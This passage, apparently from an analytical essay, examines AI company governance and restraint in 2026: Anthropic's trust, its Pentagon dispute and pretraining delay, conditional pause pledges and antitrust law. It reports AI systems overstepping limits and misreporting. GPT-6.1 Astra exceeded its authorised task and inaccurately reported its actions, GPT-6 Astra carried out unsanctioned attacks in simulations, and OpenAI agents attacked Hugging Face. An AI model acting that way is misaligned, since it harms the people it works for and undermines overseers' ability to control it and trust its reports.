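Anthropic said in September 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years "in any event", according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that quotes the announcement. Four years was the outer limit, and earlier milestones depended on time and on how much money the company had raised. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, so Anthropic had met the deadline almost a year early.

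Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops. For about five months, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive, Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had wanted to go ahead.

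The trust could have prevented this by appointing a director. It may have been looking for a candidate willing to accept a director's liabilities at a company about to go public, and such a search can easily take months. Still, choosing directors is the trust's main power, and it left a quarter of that power unused while Anthropic was writing the rules for its listing.

The trustees have also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. By late October he was no longer among the four trustees Lichtenberg lists, and the fifth seat was empty. Two of the four, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had arrived within the previous five months. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July. The other two are the chair, Neil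 "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and these careers support that description. Anthropic says in the S-1 that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety among other fields, but none of the four became known for work in that field. They may not need that background, since a former central banker knows a lot about unpopular decisions that cost investors money, and trustees can ask specialists for advice. But if Anthropic's researchers told them that a model was safe enough, they would have trouble judging the claim themselves.

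Nobody has reported a case in which the trust opposed Anthropic's management. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch pointed out that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and nothing since has shown it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, while the trust was in place, so the trustees either accepted the change or did not stop it. They may have privately raised objections and won concessions. Two months after the change, Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

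The trust now has a public commentary of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned yearly series. In the rest of the report, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. If the trustees seriously disagree with management, the commentary would be an obvious place to say so.

### Protection from shareholders, and from whom else?

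On a favourable reading, the structure removes a pressure that has led other companies to break their promises. The investor Elliott needed only about 5 percent of BP's shares to help push the company to give up its climate targets. An investor who bought 5 percent of Anthropic for $75 billion could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Shareholders also could not force a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, and that a public benefit charter exists to avoid that situation.

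The less favourable reading is that Anthropic has mostly protected its founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But founders often keep control of technology companies with no such mission. Lichtenberg cites figures that show 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control lets founders pursue whatever they want, which may be the mission today and something else in ten years.

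The trust has weakened one ordinary check on the founders. Because it controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its committee for nominating directors to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. However, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills.

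Special shares also don't protect against financial pressure from companies that don't vote. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if issued during what the contract calls a breach period. A long pause could reduce revenue and put some of that money at risk, regardless of who elects the directors. Suppliers and lenders could then have more influence over a safety decision than shareholders do.

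Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School studies companies that promise to serve more than their shareholders. He discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it is "in stark tension with profit" in an interview with Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Anthropic's share classes are part of the answer because they determine who would have the final say. They make the trustees independent of the profits and give the founders and staff a way to overrule the trustees, but they don't require anyone to choose safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

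The trust's promise will be properly tested only if its directors and the founders disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake. There is no set date for that, whereas the end of a lockup might settle the question for the pledged shares. So far the two groups seem to have agreed, or to have settled their differences in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the trust could resist management if it needed to.

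The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's stock has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees choose their own successors, so control would pass to people who made none of the original promises but would also have no shares to lose by keeping those promises.

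## Costly restraint: delayed models and refused contracts

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen its trustees block anything, but in 2026 the company itself gave up a military contract and delayed training its next model. OpenAI dropped a model weeks before its planned launch. These decisions appear to show promises holding despite large stakes, though a company can also hold back because its product is faulty, the public is angry or it expects a lawsuit, and in those cases the promise explains little of the decision.

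### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic risked a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had written these limits into its contract terms and built safeguards into the models. Amodei estimated that Anthropic already supported 98 to 99 percent of the military's potential uses, according to PPC Land.

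The Decoder reports that in a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon insisted on using commercial AI for any legal purpose, regardless of the makers' usage policies. It then told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" or lose its place in military systems. It also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

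He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His only objection to autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable, and he said they may one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic could therefore drop its limit on autonomous weapons later without contradicting itself.

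Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* that, according to its spokesman, the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. If that was true, the surveillance limit barely constrained the military, and the argument was mostly about who gets to set limits.

### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was worth about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at the time. The refusal became expensive in March, when the Pentagon carried out its threat and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court what they expected to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates:

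| Business at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million a year could shrink or disappear |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million disrupted |
| A partner that switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million in expected sales |
| The whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

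Executives who want a judge to stop the government have a reason to give high estimates of their losses. Anthropic's business also kept growing. It raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Quartz. By the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to the Chinese financial news report *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (金融界, 2026). A loss of $4 billion would be about 5 percent of those annual sales. Nobody can observe how much faster the company would have grown without the designation.

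Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. That should have limited the damage to Anthropic's business with private customers.

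On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers. A limit built into a model is harder to abandon quietly, but under this ruling it also gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude the company.

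Anthropic kept this commitment as written, and the existing rule best explains the refusal. The company wrote its limits before the Pentagon objected to them, and keeping them created the legal danger. But companies can also abandon such rules. Google deleted its own weapons pledge in 2025, and two days before refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic's leaders were more willing to lose money than to fall behind rivals. A pause would have let rivals get ahead, whereas losing military sales left Anthropic free to build its next model. Concern about its staff may also have influenced the refusal. That same day, more than 100 Google employees asked their own company for similar limits, so Anthropic could have lost researchers as well as respect by giving in.

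### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised task and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

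The decision was embarrassing because it became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had new products, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It also kept the base model it had trained for GPT-6.1 and planned to build later versions on it, so it lost some weeks of sales and some of the work, but not its largest investment.

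In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it reported scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, the model more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. That resembles the reporting problem in GPT-6.1, although the tests may have differed. OpenAI has not published a pass mark that would let outsiders compare the two decisions.

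Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but calls it negligent to let any private company make it. He also notes that GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, was far from harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson argues against the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, since investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems and OpenAI would have known this.

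The cancellation was probably at OpenAI's discretion, since Jain cited the company's own standards rather than a published threshold. OpenAI also had an ordinary product-quality reason to hold back, because customers don't want an agent with access to their email and files to exceed its instructions and misreport what it did. Public pressure was also high, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and another failure would have looked much worse.

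That attack had already led to a less visible pause. Altman said it forced OpenAI to stop training its own models for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Several outside experts thought the attack might have met the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company has promised to halt development, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Because OpenAI did not say its rule required the pause, it could decide for itself when to resume.

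### Anthropic's delay after the listing

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several forms of restraint in the second of two essays on slowing AI development. The company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

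Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, and Anthropic gave no date for resuming releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the decisions to pause releases and limit employees' use, but wrongly applies the six weeks to the release of a finished model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic kept selling its current models.

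The staffing change may cost Anthropic more than the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards this as a small first step toward a legal speed limit, for which he suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

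No published rule is known to have required any of this. Amodei attributed the postponement to a higher standard that Anthropic had "recently decided" to apply. He did not say that either of the two conditions that now require a delay under its safety framework had been met. A delay now ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whereas under the promise to pause that it dropped in February, a delay would have ended when specified safeguards were ready.

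Discretion is therefore the best explanation for this delay too, and public pressure is the next best. Over 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its market debut, and voters angry about AI had just helped Democrats win the House of Representatives. Anthropic had also become a defendant that month in a suit to stop it from developing dangerous AI. Legal risk may have added to the pressure, but the essay covers much more than a lawyer would have needed.

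### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher after the company announced the delay and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise does not by itself show that the delay cost nothing or that investors welcomed it.

Other news could explain the rise. 金融界 linked it to rumours that November sales had beaten expectations and to an analyst's forecast of about 10 percent growth in a single month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index also rose 1.45 percent that day and that Anthropic's shares had gained about 11 percent on the previous trading day. The stock was only in its second week of trading and was moving sharply, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of any one announcement.

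Even a large cost would barely move the share price. Suppose the next model will bring in an extra $20 billion a year. Starting those sales six weeks late costs about $2.3 billion, which is less than 0.25% of the value of a company worth over $1 trillion. If a rival used the six weeks to win customers permanently, the loss could be many times larger, but investors can't know that yet. They may also have valued the delay because they thought it made a disaster or harsh regulation less likely.

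The rise does show that the good news outweighed any punishment of Anthropic by investors. That matters for the next decision because managers will be slower to order a delay if they expect it to cut the company's value by a tenth.

### How much the delays prove

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics can reply with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the 46 weeks left in a year after the delay would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. If anything, this calculation overstates the effect of the delay, since only pretraining stopped.

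Outsiders also can't easily tell a pause from a gap in the schedule. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public lie. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to its employees', so they may be able to check whether the pause is real.

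The more basic objection is to the companies' judgment. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He spoke at the November protest, where the crowd demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit that autumn and called the company's culture "broken". To people who hold these views, a company proves little by setting its own standard, pausing for six weeks and then approving its own progress.

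OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Amodei replied to critics in general that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. He added that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In February, for example, he had said that it lost several hundred million dollars in sales by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't see.

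Another LessWrong reader, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated the case against stopping alone with numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it, and 60 percent if a rival does. If the rival would build it instead, stopping raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. The argument is valid, but it depends on the company's opinion of its own carefulness, which Coxon and the coalition dispute. If several companies made the same calculation about one another, at least one would be wrong.

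### Slowing down only if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way out of this problem. In an essay by its cofounder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the company wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay's conditions were that well-funded laboratories in several countries stop under the same terms and that each be able to check on the others. Anthropic warned that companies can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, Quartz reports.

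On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability arrives. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further than the statement and said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, so signing it did not commit anyone to giving anything up.

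Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. With invented scores for two laboratories, where higher is better, it looks like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | You 3, rival 3 | You 0, rival 4 |
| **You race** | You 4, rival 0 | You 1, rival 1 |

Each laboratory scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. If each can see what the other is doing and slows down only while the other does, neither can keep getting the 4 points for racing alone, and slowing down together becomes the better choice.

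A company's promise to slow down if others do has little force when no one can check whether the others have slowed. On the game show *Golden Balls*, players who said they would split if the other player did were no more reliable than the rest, but they chose in secret and could not confirm that the condition held. Verification would fix that weakness. Until it exists, a company can keep racing without breaking its promise, because the condition never comes true. Its efforts to develop ways to verify compliance are then better evidence of its intentions than the promise.

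### The antitrust problem

Even if the companies could check on each other, an agreement to pause might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

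A safety motive might not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

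The antitrust risk grows with the strength of the promise. A company that pauses alone, as Anthropic did in November, makes no agreement and faces little risk. If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who orders a pause when a model fails a test, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact but still ties one company's output to another's results. A formal pact carries the most risk because the notification duties, inspections and penalties that would make it work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

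Companies could use this legal doubt as an excuse, but they have also asked for a law that would remove it. Felstead argues that the cleanest solution is a statute ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for something close to that, a power to block the training or release of models that pass set thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Felstead had written in June that no such law was imminent. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said that AI regulation would be a top priority if they won a majority, which they did in November.
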